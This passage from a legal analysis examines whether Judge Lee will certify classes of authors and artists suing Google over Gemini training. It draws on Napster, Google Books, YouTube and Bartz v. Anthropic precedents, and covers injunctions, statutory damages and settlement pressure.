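Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence of training at a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She said that Claude's "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. Nine days later she sounded more frustrated. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of Claude's output.

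These remarks suggest that she wants to sort the material into groups, which is roughly what she would need to do with Google's books and pictures, but they do not reliably show how she will rule. The plaintiffs may have an easier task here because they complain about copying in training, and training varies less than a chatbot's answers.

She has also been cautious about licensing markets. In March 2025 she refused to restrict Anthropic's use of the lyrics while the case continued, partly because the publishers wanted her to define a market for AI training licences before anyone had decided whether training required a licence. Smith and Furniss would have to overcome the same objection.

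She does not appear to have ruled on fair use since the October hearings. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists her opinion as "TBA." In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a California federal judge dismissed the publishers' claims on 4 November but let them amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. That case is therefore further from a decision on fair use.

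The Images Class has less precedent to rely on, since all these AI rulings concern text. *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which Sarah Andersen and Jingna Zhang are also plaintiffs, could produce a ruling on image generators. The judge had scheduled a hearing in that case for 4 November 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026), though the blog noted that schedules in most of the AI cases had already been postponed at least once.

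### Did the rulings depend on particular works?

The judges mostly did not decide fair use work by work. Judge Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with the training questions and the original opinions to decide whether Ross had copied protected expression, and concluded that it had undeniably copied 2,243 of them. He then made a single fair use ruling for all 2,243. Judge Alsup likewise made one ruling on training for three authors who wrote different kinds of books, and Judge Chhabria made one for thirteen authors.

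This is good evidence that a court can decide fair use for a large group, but the plaintiffs need more. One company owned all the headnotes, and they served one market. The *Bartz* and *Kadrey* authors did not ask the judges to treat a cookbook differently from a novel. Alsup later certified a class and remarked that common evidence could settle fair use, but the class covered pirated downloads, not training. His remark therefore does not show how he would have handled the question of market harm from training across millions of books.

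Nguyen and Porter argue in *The AI Input Class* (2025) that class actions suit these claims because AI companies treated all the creators in functionally the same way. Their argument is convincing on the purpose of the copying and mostly convincing on the amount. It applies less well to harm, because two authors whom Google treated identically could still lose very different amounts of business.

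Judge Lee could respond to those differences by creating subclasses, for example for textbooks, novels and photographs. This would be far more manageable than a separate inquiry for each work, but each subclass would need a typical named plaintiff, and none of the eight has claimed to write textbooks. Subclasses would also help with a possible conflict of interest, because textbook authors might want to argue that Gemini replaces their books, as in *Ross*, while romance novelists might prefer to argue that AI floods their market.

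She could also certify only the common questions about fair use, such as why Google copied the works. That would save time, but it would not decide the defence, because courts weigh all four factors together. A jury would still have to hear about harm to the market. The plaintiffs have not yet shown publicly that Smith can measure that harm for both a bestselling novel and a little-known book of photographs.

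## How have courts ruled on similar copyright classes?

American judges have usually refused to certify classes of copyright owners. According to White & Case's *The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up* (2025), plaintiffs had sought class certification in only about ten intellectual property cases since 2003. Nearly all of those attempts failed because issues such as ownership and validity varied too much between plaintiffs. But two judges in the Northern District of California, where Judge Lee sits, have certified large copyright classes, one in 2005 and one in 2025. She doesn't have to follow either ruling, since one district judge's decision does not bind another.

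### Napster and the music publishers

Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers. In January 2000 the songwriters Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller and the publisher Frank Music sued Napster on behalf of other music publishers, as Judge Marilyn Hall Patel noted in *Order Granting Mtn PI* (2000). Napster later went bankrupt, and the publishers pursued Bertelsmann, a German media group that had financed it.

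Judge Patel certified the class in 2005. She accepted that ownership, registration and actual losses would eventually need examining one work at a time. But every claim began with Napster users copying music and depended on Bertelsmann's part in running the network. She preferred to decide those questions once rather than in potentially thousands of lawsuits. She also certified the class before the publishers had chosen between statutory damages and proof of their actual losses.

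Copying should be easier to prove against Google than it was against Bertelsmann. Napster's users made the copies, so the publishers had to show why Bertelsmann, an investor, was responsible for them, whereas Google copied the books and pictures itself. Ownership may be harder to prove, because music publishers track rights as part of their business and many illustrators do not. Judge Patel did not list licences among the individual issues, so her ruling is of little help to the plaintiffs on Google's terms of service.

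In the *Motion for Class Certification*, the plaintiffs say that courts have certified "cases just like this one." One of their examples is *Flo & Eddie v. Sirius XM* (2015), in which a Los Angeles judge certified a class of owners of sound recordings made before 1972. The comparison is weak because those owners sued under California law over songs that a satellite radio company had broadcast, and nobody had to search through training data to identify the songs.

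### Why an appeals court set aside the class against Google Books

In 2012 Judge Denny Chin certified a class of authors in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the suit over Google's scanning of library books. Google had copied whole books in the same way without asking permission, and he wrote that whether this was infringement "does not depend on any individualized considerations." He also thought it would be unjust to make each author sue alone.

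In July 2013, the Second Circuit set aside Judge Chin's decision to certify a class of authors suing Google over its book search, without deciding whether the class satisfied Rule 23. It told him to rule on fair use first, because the answer might end the case and would affect the analysis of commonality, typicality and predominance. The judges also saw some merit in Google's argument that many authors, perhaps most, benefited from the book search and did not want the lawsuit. Judge Chin found fair use four months later, and the class was never certified again.

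The plaintiffs quote the 2012 decision and add that the appeals court vacated it "on other grounds." This is accurate, since the Second Circuit did not reject Judge Chin's reasoning on predominance. It vacated the decision because he had not yet decided fair use. Judge Lee has not decided fair use either, so the plaintiffs could face the same objection.

She still has good reasons to rule on certification first. The Second Circuit's decision does not bind a court in California, and both sides have already spent heavily on the certification dispute. Deciding certification first also protects Google. If she ruled on fair use first, other authors could wait for the result, then join the class if Google lost or stay out and sue elsewhere if Google won.

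A court in New York also seems to be taking up fair use first. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in October supporting the copyright owners suing OpenAI there, while Judge Sidney Stein considered the defendants' motions for summary judgment.

### Two failed classes against YouTube

Google's most useful precedent is *Schneider v. YouTube*. Maria Schneider, a jazz composer, and two companies, Uniglobe Entertainment and AST Publishing, sued YouTube and its owner, Google. They accused YouTube of letting piracy flourish while denying ordinary creators access to Content ID, its system for automatically finding copies of a work. They proposed four classes and, as a fallback, a class limited to particular issues, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions to Certify Class and Exclude Experts*. Judge James Donato refused to certify any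 of them on 22 May 2023.

Licensing was a large part of why Judge Donato refused to let a copyright case against YouTube proceed as a class action. He expected that whether YouTube had a licence for each work would be "a matter of intense inquiry at trial," as quoted in Radio X's *YouTube Won't Face Copyright Class Action Over Anti-Piracy Tools, Judge Rules* (2023). The answer would depend on facts unique to each work and owner.

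Goldman (2023), in *Class Certification Denied Over Rightsowners' Demands for Content ID Access*, describes how complicated the facts about ownership and permission could become. Owners had transferred rights, signed distribution licences and appointed agents to enforce their copyrights, and somebody in the chain might also have uploaded the work voluntarily. Schneider did not understand the chain of ownership for her own music. Goldman remains sceptical of all class actions by copyright owners, partly because he thinks courts also have to decide fair use individually.

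Judge Donato repeated a remark from an earlier case against YouTube that copyright claims are "poor candidates for class-action treatment." TorrentFreak's *What Remains of Content ID Lawsuit Seems Unlikely to Change YouTube* also quotes the remark. The English Premier League and other video owners brought the earlier case, and Judge Louis Stanton (2013) refused to certify a class because the common issues did not predominate. White & Case recall that he called the case a "Frankenstein monster posing as a class action."

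These rulings are weak precedents on the question of copying in the Gemini case. YouTube's users had uploaded the videos, so a jury would have had to compare each one with the original work and decide whether its uploader had permission. Google chose Gemini's training data itself and put it through a common process.

*Schneider* is a much stronger precedent on licences because it also involved Google and a similar argument that owners had granted permission by uploading their work. Judge Donato refused to certify a class even for particular issues, so the plaintiffs' fallback request may fail as well.

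Schneider and the two companies could still have tried their own claims, and a jury trial was due to begin on 12 June 2023. *YouTube Hit with Class Action Over Rampant Copyright Infringement* reports that they asked to drop the case the day before. Their reasons aren't public, but this would be expected if suing Google alone costs more than it is worth. That gives the Gemini plaintiffs some support for arguing that a class action is superior to individual suits.

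In July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who sits in the same district and once presided over the Gemini case, said her "tentative view" was to deny certification of another copyright class, according to Daily Journal's *Meta poised to defeat class certification in copyright suit* (2026). In that case, *Cook v. Meta*, artists accuse Meta of letting advertisers use their work without permission. She was concerned about commonality and typicality, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads*. There is no public sign of a final order. Outsiders made the advertisements, so the case has the same weakness as *Schneider* and would help Google only modestly.

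### The authors' class against Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was the first AI copyright case with a certified class. In his *Order on Class Certification* of 17 July 2025, Judge Alsup considered three collections of pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 (196,640 files) in early 2021, about five million files from LibGen that June, and about two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), a copy of Z-Library, in July 2022.

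In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup certified a single class covering books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and called it "the classic case for certification." Because he had ruled a month earlier that training on books was fair use, the class's claims covered only a few enormous downloads.

The pirate library LibGen came with a catalogue that listed each book's title, author, publisher, edition and ISBN. Each entry also had a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. The same file always produces the same code, so Anthropic's copy could be checked against the catalogue. Anthropic's co-founder had downloaded this catalogue and explained its columns to colleagues. Before downloading from PiLiMi, the company compared the two collections to avoid taking the same books twice.

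Anthropic objected that some entries were wrong. Its expert had reviewed 13,733 complaints from LibGen users, about one for every 400 books, but would not say whether the error rate exceeded one percent. Judge Alsup counted this against Anthropic because Anthropic had all the information. He relied on a Ninth Circuit rule that a defendant cannot defeat a class with "mere speculation" about individual issues.

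That rule could also hurt Google, because Patry gave no figures for how often ownership is disputed. But Google has some concrete examples, including Larson's testimony about her own books, and it can produce the terms users accepted.

For doubtful files, Judge Alsup approved a method designed by Ben Zhao, the authors' expert:

1. Split a known book into sentences and discard those shorter than ten words, since common phrases would cause false matches.
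2. Compute a hash for each remaining sentence.
3. Do the same for the file that Anthropic downloaded, and compare the two sets of hashes.
4. If only some match, check where they fall. Matches spread throughout the file suggest the same book, while a cluster may mean that a different book quotes from it.
5. Have a person check any remaining doubtful cases.

Anthropic's expert did not find a single case in which this method had identified a book that the company lacked.

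### The classes Judge Alsup refused

Books3 had no separate catalogue. Its filenames sometimes gave a title and an author, but one file was called "math." A title and author could also match several editions with different copyrights. 1,284 files had no text, and another 3,750 contained only part of a book or had other defects.

Those files made up less than three percent of the collection, so their defects alone would not have prevented class certification. The harder problem was that the authors had no convincing way to identify the other books quickly. Judge Alsup thought a better method might exist, but he was unwilling to make the owners of LibGen books wait for it.

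Judge William Alsup also refused to certify a class for printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. He had already ruled that both the scanning and the training were fair use, so very little was left for trial. The plaintiffs said Anthropic had made other copies too, but he found their evidence too vague.

### How he planned to find the owners

The certified class had the same registration deadlines as the Books Class and also included beneficial owners. The plaintiffs in the Google case seem to have borrowed the wording but left out a few words, which would explain the odd grammar of their definition.

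Unlike the Books Class definition, Judge Alsup's accepted Amazon's product number as well as an ISBN, so it could include self-published e-books. It also covered only owners of the right to make copies, which would leave out a studio that had bought the film rights to a novel. The Books Class definition does not expressly exclude such a studio.

He made certification conditional on a list of the works. The authors had until 1 September 2025, about six weeks, to file one with each book's title, author, publisher, registration number and identifying number. Books without complete information would be excluded. He ordered Anthropic to hand over the relevant records by 1 August.

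The plan did not require anyone to establish the ownership of every book in advance:

- The authors' lawyers would write to the author, publisher and copyright owner listed for each work, and to publishers generally.
- Anyone who wanted money would claim it under oath and notify everyone else who might have rights in the book.
- Nobody would receive payment until 70 days after those notices went out, which gave other owners time to object.
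- If two people claimed the same book, the judge or a jury would decide between them.

He could also exclude disputed books or cancel certification if the conflicts became overwhelming. This approach is a practical answer to much of Google's argument about ownership, because most publishers and authors have no reason to fight each other in court. It is less useful for licences, because Google itself would be objecting, possibly with grounds to do so for a very large number of claims.

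Judge Alsup was also flexible about who could represent the class. Andrea Bartz and Kirk Wallace Johnson had transferred their rights to companies set up to manage their work, so he appointed the companies in their place. The Google plaintiffs could cite this decision if Judge Lee finds a defect in Larson's copyright ownership.

Anthropic argued that some writers liked its chatbot and would oppose the suit, much as Google had argued about book search. Judge Alsup answered that such writers could opt out and let Anthropic use their books for free. Anthropic also warned of ruinous damages, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, which binds Judge Lee too, the size of a possible award is not a reason to refuse a class.

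He saw no conflict over damages because all the members had registered early enough to seek statutory damages. In 2011 the Second Circuit threw out a settlement for freelance writers because the same people had represented both writers with timely registrations and writers with much weaker claims. The registration limits in the Google case should help avoid that conflict.

No appeals court reviewed the *Bartz* ruling. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to hear an appeal but settled before the court answered. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

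### Are Google's records more like LibGen's or Books3's?

The plaintiffs claim that Google kept better records than those for Books3. They rely on testimony from Andrew Dai, a lead engineer on Gemini, but they blacked out that testimony.

The claim is plausible because AI companies have their own reasons to know which books they hold. Anthropic used its records to avoid training on duplicates and to compare the value of different kinds of books. It also needed to stop its chatbot from reproducing copyrighted text. Google presumably had similar needs. But software can remove duplicate text without knowing its title or author, so records that are adequate for engineering may not be adequate for notifying owners.

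Books that publishers supplied probably came with records at least as good as LibGen's. Scraped text may be even harder to identify than the files in Books3, because even a badly named Books3 file corresponded to a single book.

Google can respond that the best-documented books are also the ones it obtained lawfully, unlike the pirated books in the certified *Bartz* class. *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* (Southern, 2026) reports that publishers in a separate class action allege Google trained Gemini, without their permission, on works they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Google Scholar. Even so, a jury would probably see a difference between misusing a publisher's file and downloading a pirated copy of the same book.

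This makes the Google case look more like the scanned books class, which Judge Alsup refused to certify because Anthropic had already won on fair use. He did not hold that lawfully acquired books were unsuitable for a class action. If Judge Lee certifies a class before deciding the fair use defence, she could later decide it in Google's favour against every member at once.

The plaintiffs therefore have a dilemma, because the Pirated Books Subclass is their closest match to *Bartz* but may have the worst records.

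### AI cases still waiting for a decision

Other judges may not give Judge Lee much guidance soon. Both sides in *Kadrey v. Meta* still listed class certification as an open question in their June filing, *Kadrey v Meta Joint Case Management* (2026). Judge Chhabria had let the authors amend their complaint nearly three years after they sued, mainly to add a claim for contributory infringement. But he refused their request for evidence about the class, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*.

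The artists suing Stability AI and other makers of image generators will wait even longer. In September 2026 Judge William Orrick moved the hearing on certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). Andersen and Zhang are plaintiffs in both cases, so Judge Lee will probably be the first to decide whether they can represent other artists in a suit over AI training. *Bartz* is of little use to her on this question because it was only about books.

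### Can these class actions work, and could they lead to licences?

Legal scholars disagree about whether Rule 23 suits these claims. Chang argues against most classes seeking actual damages, saying a court would have to determine whether each work was in the training data, how it affected the model and whether its owner suffered real harm. The last point draws on *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages.

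Part of this argument is too demanding, because an author who sues over copying does not have to show how her book changed the model. Copying the book is enough unless Google has a defence. Chang also writes that no court had ruled on certification in these cases, but Judge Alsup had done so in July 2025. His ruling shows that a court can sometimes identify the works, at least when the defendant downloaded a catalogue along with them.

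Chang's objection to statutory damages is more persuasive. Many artists who are prolific or have little money do not register their work in time to claim these damages, and the proposed classes against Google would exclude those artists.

As an alternative, Chang recommends certifying common issues early and appointing neutral technical experts. Judge Donato's refusal to certify an issues class in *Schneider* suggests that certifying common issues won't always be easier. In the Google case, Magistrate Judge van Keulen has declined to consider a special master.

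Nguyen and Porter are much more optimistic about claims over copying works to train a model, like those against Google. They accept that claims about a model's output would be harder to certify because they need more individual proof.

Nguyen and Porter also hope that class actions will lead to "fair licensing." An individual illustrator has almost no bargaining power against Google, but a class could negotiate payment and terms for future training, subject to a judge's approval. Nguyen and Porter would require that creators can opt out, that the AI company cannot expand the licence on its own, and that human authors are credited. They recognise that a bad deal could pay artists a token amount for giving up control of their work.

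The settlement in *Bartz* is weak evidence that a class settlement could license future training, because it paid only for past copying. *Authors Guild v. Google* gives a more direct reason for doubt. In 2011, before he certified the class, Judge Chin rejected a proposed settlement that would have let Google sell access to whole books unless their copyright owners opted out. He thought it went far beyond the original dispute over scanning and snippets, and suggested that many objections would disappear if owners had to opt in.

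A licence for AI training would be closer to what the plaintiffs are suing over now. But if owners had to opt in, Google would still need to find and persuade a very large number of them. If they only had the right to opt out, a judge would have to be willing to license the work of owners who had never responded to a notice.

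## What could the class win, and what would follow a ruling?

The plaintiffs want money for the copying Google has already done and a court order restricting how it trains its models in future. Class certification would not give them either, but it would let them ask for both on behalf of every copyright owner in the class, which would raise the amount at stake from a few million dollars to billions.

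### A ban on training without a licence

The plaintiffs' *Motion for Class Certification* seeks an injunction barring Google from copying or using class members' works to train generative AI "absent a proper license." Courthouse News Service reported that at the February hearing the plaintiffs also wanted Google to be transparent when it tries to use copyrighted work. That adds a lot to the written request, because the Copyright Act gives owners no general right to learn who has copied their work. To check that Google obeys the ban, a judge could still order it to report what it uses.

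The plaintiffs seek this order under Rule 23(b)(2). The rule requires that a single order be appropriate for the whole class, but it does not require common questions to predominate over individual ones. The plaintiffs argue that a ban would benefit every member equally.

Google's licences are the weak point in this argument. If the terms of service let Google train on cartoons that Andersen uploaded, she has no right to stop it from using those files, while a novelist who never uploaded anything may have that right. The words "absent a proper license" avoid this problem by excluding licensed works, but someone would still have to decide which licences are proper. Members of a (b)(2) class also have no automatic right to opt out. This probably matters little here, since an author who wants Gemini to learn from her novel could give Google a free licence.

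Even if the plaintiffs won at trial, they would not automatically get the injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a court should normally grant one to any owner who proves infringement, and noted that it had taken the same view in copyright cases. The owner must show four things:

1. The owner has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies cannot adequately compensate for it.
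3. An injunction is justified when the court weighs the hardship to each side.
4. The injunction would not harm the public interest.

The first two will be difficult for these plaintiffs because of their own evidence. Smith and Furniss say there is a market in which AI companies pay for training material. If an author would have accepted a fee, a court can award her money instead. The plaintiffs could answer that a payment afterwards does not replace the right to refuse, and that some illustrators would not license their work for AI at any price. This is a good answer for those illustrators, but awkward for a class that also includes publishers who sell such licences.

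The Ninth Circuit does not presume irreparable harm in copyright cases. In *Perfect 10 v. Google* (2011), a publisher of nude photographs said that Google's services were driving it towards bankruptcy, but the court refused an injunction because the publisher had not shown that Google caused its losses. In March 2025, Judge Lee similarly found that music publishers had not shown irreparable harm from Anthropic's use of their lyrics. The publishers wanted an order before trial, however, while the writers and artists would be asking for one after they had won. In the same month, Google and the plaintiffs were already disputing whether an injunction could be justified, according to Law360's *Google, Alphabet Say AI Copyright Claims Lacking, Seek To Strike Class* (2025).

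### Would Google have to retrain Gemini?

An injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so Judge Lee could not just order Google to stop infringing copyrights. Google would need a list of the class works. It could then search its stored datasets for them, delete or set aside the matches, and filter the works out of new material before training. It would face the same matching problems as McCarron's team, especially with pictures.

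The order would also protect fewer works than the plaintiffs suggested at the hearing. The classes cover registered works that Google has already used. The order would probably not cover a novel published after the judgment or an unregistered web comic.

The request is worded to cover training, so read literally, it would let Google keep running a version of Gemini it had already trained. It is less clear whether Google could build the next version from the current one. Engineers sometimes continue training an existing model, or train a new one on text generated by an older model, and either could arguably count as "using" the books in the older model's training data. The plaintiffs include works used for the "descendants" of the At-Issue Models in their class definition, but they do not mention descendants in their request for an injunction.

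The plaintiffs could also ask the court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can reproduce them, which Section 503 of the Copyright Act allows. For such an order to cover Gemini, they would have to prove that its parameters contain copies of their works, which is the most contestable claim in their complaint.

There is no dependable way to remove one book completely from a finished model, so an order that covered the model itself would probably require Google to train a replacement without the class works. That would be an enormous hardship for Google, and the public would lose a widely used product. A court could instead let Google keep the model and pay for it. An order limited to future training would be much easier to justify under *eBay*.

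### How much could a jury award?

The plaintiffs mainly want statutory damages. Under 17 U.S.C. 504(c), a jury can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The registration rules in the class definitions are meant to ensure that every member qualifies.

Nobody has published a count of the works in this case. Suppose, purely to illustrate the arithmetic, that Google infringed 500,000 of them:

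| Award per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the minimum | $375 million |
| $30,000, the most without wilfulness | $15 billion |
| $150,000, the most for wilful infringement | $75 billion |

The largest total is 200 times the smallest, for the same books and the same copying.

Google would owe one award per work, however many copies it made. If Google trained both PaLM and Gemini on a novel, several times each, the novel would still count once. It would also count once if several people owned it. An author and publisher who agreed to split a $3,000 award equally would get $1,500 each. Publishers Weekly's *Judge rules class action suit against Anthropic can proceed* (2025) quotes Judge Alsup's view that both benefit from enforcing the copyright "however they then divide the benefit."

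Deciding what counts as one work can be harder for pictures. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work. But in *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), the Ninth Circuit allowed separate awards for property photographs that a company had registered in groups, because each photograph had its own economic value. A photographer with 200 pictures in one registration could therefore claim 200 awards, while all the drawings in an illustrated book might qualify for only one.

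The plaintiffs say the calculation is straightforward, with the number of infringed works multiplied by the statutory penalty. But the jury has to choose the penalty first. It may consider how Google behaved and how much it would take to deter a company of its size, which are questions common to the whole class. It may also consider what the owner lost, which could be very different for a bestseller and a forgotten cookbook. Google argues that damages must be proved work by work, and in October 2026 it said that the textbook authors' own arguments supported this view, PayAuthors reported.

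Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Leyva v. Medline* (2013), differences in damages alone cannot defeat the class. The jury could choose one amount for all the books or a separate amount for each subclass. An owner of a very valuable work might do better by suing alone.

### Was the copying wilful?

The size of the award depends most on whether Google broke the law wilfully. The plaintiffs say that it did so knowingly, "from the CEO on down," because it feared falling behind OpenAI and was confident that it could afford the resulting lawsuits. They blacked out most of the documents they cite for this. Google's state of mind should be a question common to the whole class, since its executives did not form a separate intention about each work.

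Google can reply that it believed training was fair use. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), an infringer does not act wilfully if it reasonably and in good faith believes that it is not infringing. Two federal judges have since accepted fair use defences for training, which makes it hard to call that belief unreasonable. But this argument would help Google less with pirated books, especially if its engineers knew where the files came from. The plaintiffs also complain that Google's witnesses claimed legal privilege when asked about some of the company's decisions. If Google wants to tell a jury that its lawyers had approved the copying, it may have to disclose their advice.

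Very large totals can also be unconstitutional. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls. At the statutory minimum of $500 each, the damages came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the total was so severe that it violated due process. Google could raise the same objection to an award of $15 billion, and perhaps to a much smaller one.

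The plaintiffs say they could instead seek their actual losses and the profits Google made from the infringement. This looks much harder to do for a class, because an economist would have to separate the profit that came from books and pictures from the profit that came from Google's engineers, computers and other data. Statutory damages exist partly to spare copyright owners that kind of proof.

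### What Anthropic paid

The only comparable class to reach a payout is the one in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026). That is about four times the statutory minimum and one-fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. The settlement covered far fewer books than the seven million files Anthropic had downloaded, because the files included duplicates and many books did not meet the registration and ISBN requirements. The number of eligible works in Google's training data could shrink in the same way once somebody compiled a list.

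Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, as Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026) reported. It did not have to retrain Claude. The authors gave up claims over past copying but did not give the company a licence for future training.

Judge Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, unless a court allowed a late appeal to proceed.

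Anthropic's first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. They were $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 works, about 70 percent of the full award, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). By default, the author and publisher of a traditionally published book each get half. Anthropic's stock market listing in November required it to pay the last $450 million within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

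If the owners of a book disagree about how to divide the money, it is paid in a later round. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, they can take the disagreement to a neutral special master appointed by the court. The settlement is useful evidence for the Google plaintiffs because nearly all the claimed books were ready for payment without a trial over who owned them. It is little help in assessing Google's licences, since Anthropic had no similar defence.

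Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is a poor guide to what Google might pay. Anthropic settled after Judge Alsup had ruled that its pirate library was not fair use, with a trial only months away. Google has not lost on fair use, and it says it acquired its books and pictures legitimately. The settlement included no class of visual artists, so it set no price for a cartoon or a photograph. Google can also take more risk, because $1.5 billion was less than a week's profit for its parent company, which earned about $100 billion in 2024.

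### Why certification creates pressure to settle

Without a class, Google faces claims from only eight people. If they had 50 registered works between them and won the maximum damages for each, Google would owe $7.5 million. If a class covered 500,000 works and won $30,000 for each, Google would owe $15 billion. Even if Google thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning against the class, its expected loss would be $750 million, excluding legal fees.

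A defendant in that position may pay to settle a claim that it would probably defeat. Anthropic and the authors announced their settlement about six weeks after Judge Alsup certified the class. Anthropic was also under pressure because it would have had to defend its pirated library to a jury, but it is very unlikely that the company would have paid $1.5 billion to settle with only three authors.

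Google has resisted this kind of pressure before. It fought Oracle for more than a decade over Java code and won in the Supreme Court. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* puts Oracle's claim at $8.8 billion. In 2025 Google let a privacy class action go to a jury, which awarded $425 million (Law360, *Google Users' Atty Fee To Be In 'Realm' Of $147M, Judge Says*). The users had asked for more than $31 billion.

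The plaintiffs answer that Google would face almost no pressure without a class. They cite Judge Alsup's prediction in *Bartz* that authors who could not sue as a class would probably not sue. An author can recover at most $150,000 in statutory damages for one novel, and the experts needed to search Google's data and explain it to a jury could easily cost more.

This argument is strong but a little overstated. A court can make Google pay a winning author's legal fees if she registered the work's copyright in time, which gives lawyers some reason to take individual cases. It can also order her to pay Google's fees if she loses. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal in the Copyright Office, is cheaper, but Google could decline to take part. For most writers and illustrators, refusing to certify a class would probably end any realistic chance of payment. Certifying one, however,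 could give their lawyers more bargaining power than the merits of the case justify.

### The rulings Judge Lee could make

If Judge Lee granted the whole request, the plaintiffs could seek damages and an injunction for the owners of books and images. She might instead certify a class for books but not images, or only the subclasses with the best records. She might also allow a class for the injunction but not for damages, which would remove most of the financial pressure on Google. Her questions at the hearing about dividing the claims suggest she has considered some of these options.

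She could also certify only particular issues under Rule 23(c)(4). In *Valentino v. Carter-Wallace* (1996), the Ninth Circuit said a judge may sometimes do this even if common questions do not predominate in the case as a whole. A jury might decide, for example, whether Google copied books from a particular dataset and whether it acted wilfully. If the answers favoured the owners, the remaining questions of ownership and damages could lead to thousands of small claims, or to a settlement to avoid them. If Google won on an issue essential to every claim, it would defeat the claims of the entire class.

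If the judge refused to certify any class, the eight plaintiffs could continue with their own claims. Chrome users did this after they failed to get a class certified in their privacy suit against Google, and a judge later let most of their claims proceed, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*. The music copyright owners in *Schneider v. YouTube* dropped their case instead.

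Everyone else would have to sue before the copyright deadline, which is normally three years. Under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), a proposed class action pauses that deadline for the people it would cover, and the time starts running again if the judge refuses certification. They can use the extra time to sue individually, but *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018) prevents them from using it to start another class action. Changes to the class definition could leave some people with less time to sue. A Canadian novelist was outside the class proposed in December 2024, so Google could argue that her time kept running until the plaintiffs included her in October 2025.

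Whether Judge Lee certifies the class or refuses to, she can change her decision at any time before final judgment, for example if McCarron's method turns out to work badly on a larger set of books. She could also end the class by granting Google's request for sanctions.

### Telling the members

If the judge certifies a class for damages, its members must receive the best practicable notice, including individual notice to those the parties can identify with reasonable effort. The notice must explain the claims, who belongs to the class, how to opt out, and that the judgment will bind anyone who stays in. If the class seeks only an injunction, the judge can decide whether notice is necessary.

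The plaintiffs would normally pay for notifying class members before they had won anything. They could write to the owners named in registration records, but some addresses will be decades old and some authors will have died. Publishers could help find novelists, but an illustrator who has moved several times may have no company keeping track of her.

In *Bartz*, owners could look up their books on a website. They had until 9 February 2026 to leave the class and until 30 March to claim money. Class members in the Google case would have a harder choice if notice came before trial, because they would have to decide whether to stay in the class without knowing if there would be any money to claim.

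### An early appeal

A party must normally wait until a case ends to appeal. Rule 23(f) makes an exception for decisions on class certification, but the losing side has 14 days to ask the appeals court for permission. The Supreme Court held in *Nutraceutical v. Lambert* (2019) that courts cannot extend this deadline, even if the delay seems excusable.

The Ninth Circuit does not have to accept the appeal. In *Chamberlan v. Ford* (2005), it said that it would usually accept such appeals in three situations: when a questionable decision would effectively end the case for one side, when the decision raises an unsettled and fundamental legal question about class actions, or when the decision is plainly wrong. Either side might have a plausible request, since Google could point to the pressure to settle and the plaintiffs could say that most owners will never sue alone. No appeals court has yet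 decided whether copyright owners can challenge AI training as a class.

Asking for an appeal does not stop the case unless Judge Lee or the Ninth Circuit orders a pause. If neither does, the two sides could be preparing for trial or negotiating while the Ninth Circuit decides whether to hear the appeal.

### Is there still a trial in January 2027?

Judge Lee revised the timetable in August 2025, setting the trial for 19 January 2027 and making 11 September 2026 the last day for hearing requests to decide claims without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amended scheduling order in In re Google Gen AI Litigation*. On 19 February 2026, the day before the certification hearing, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that she had stayed discovery until she rules on the class.

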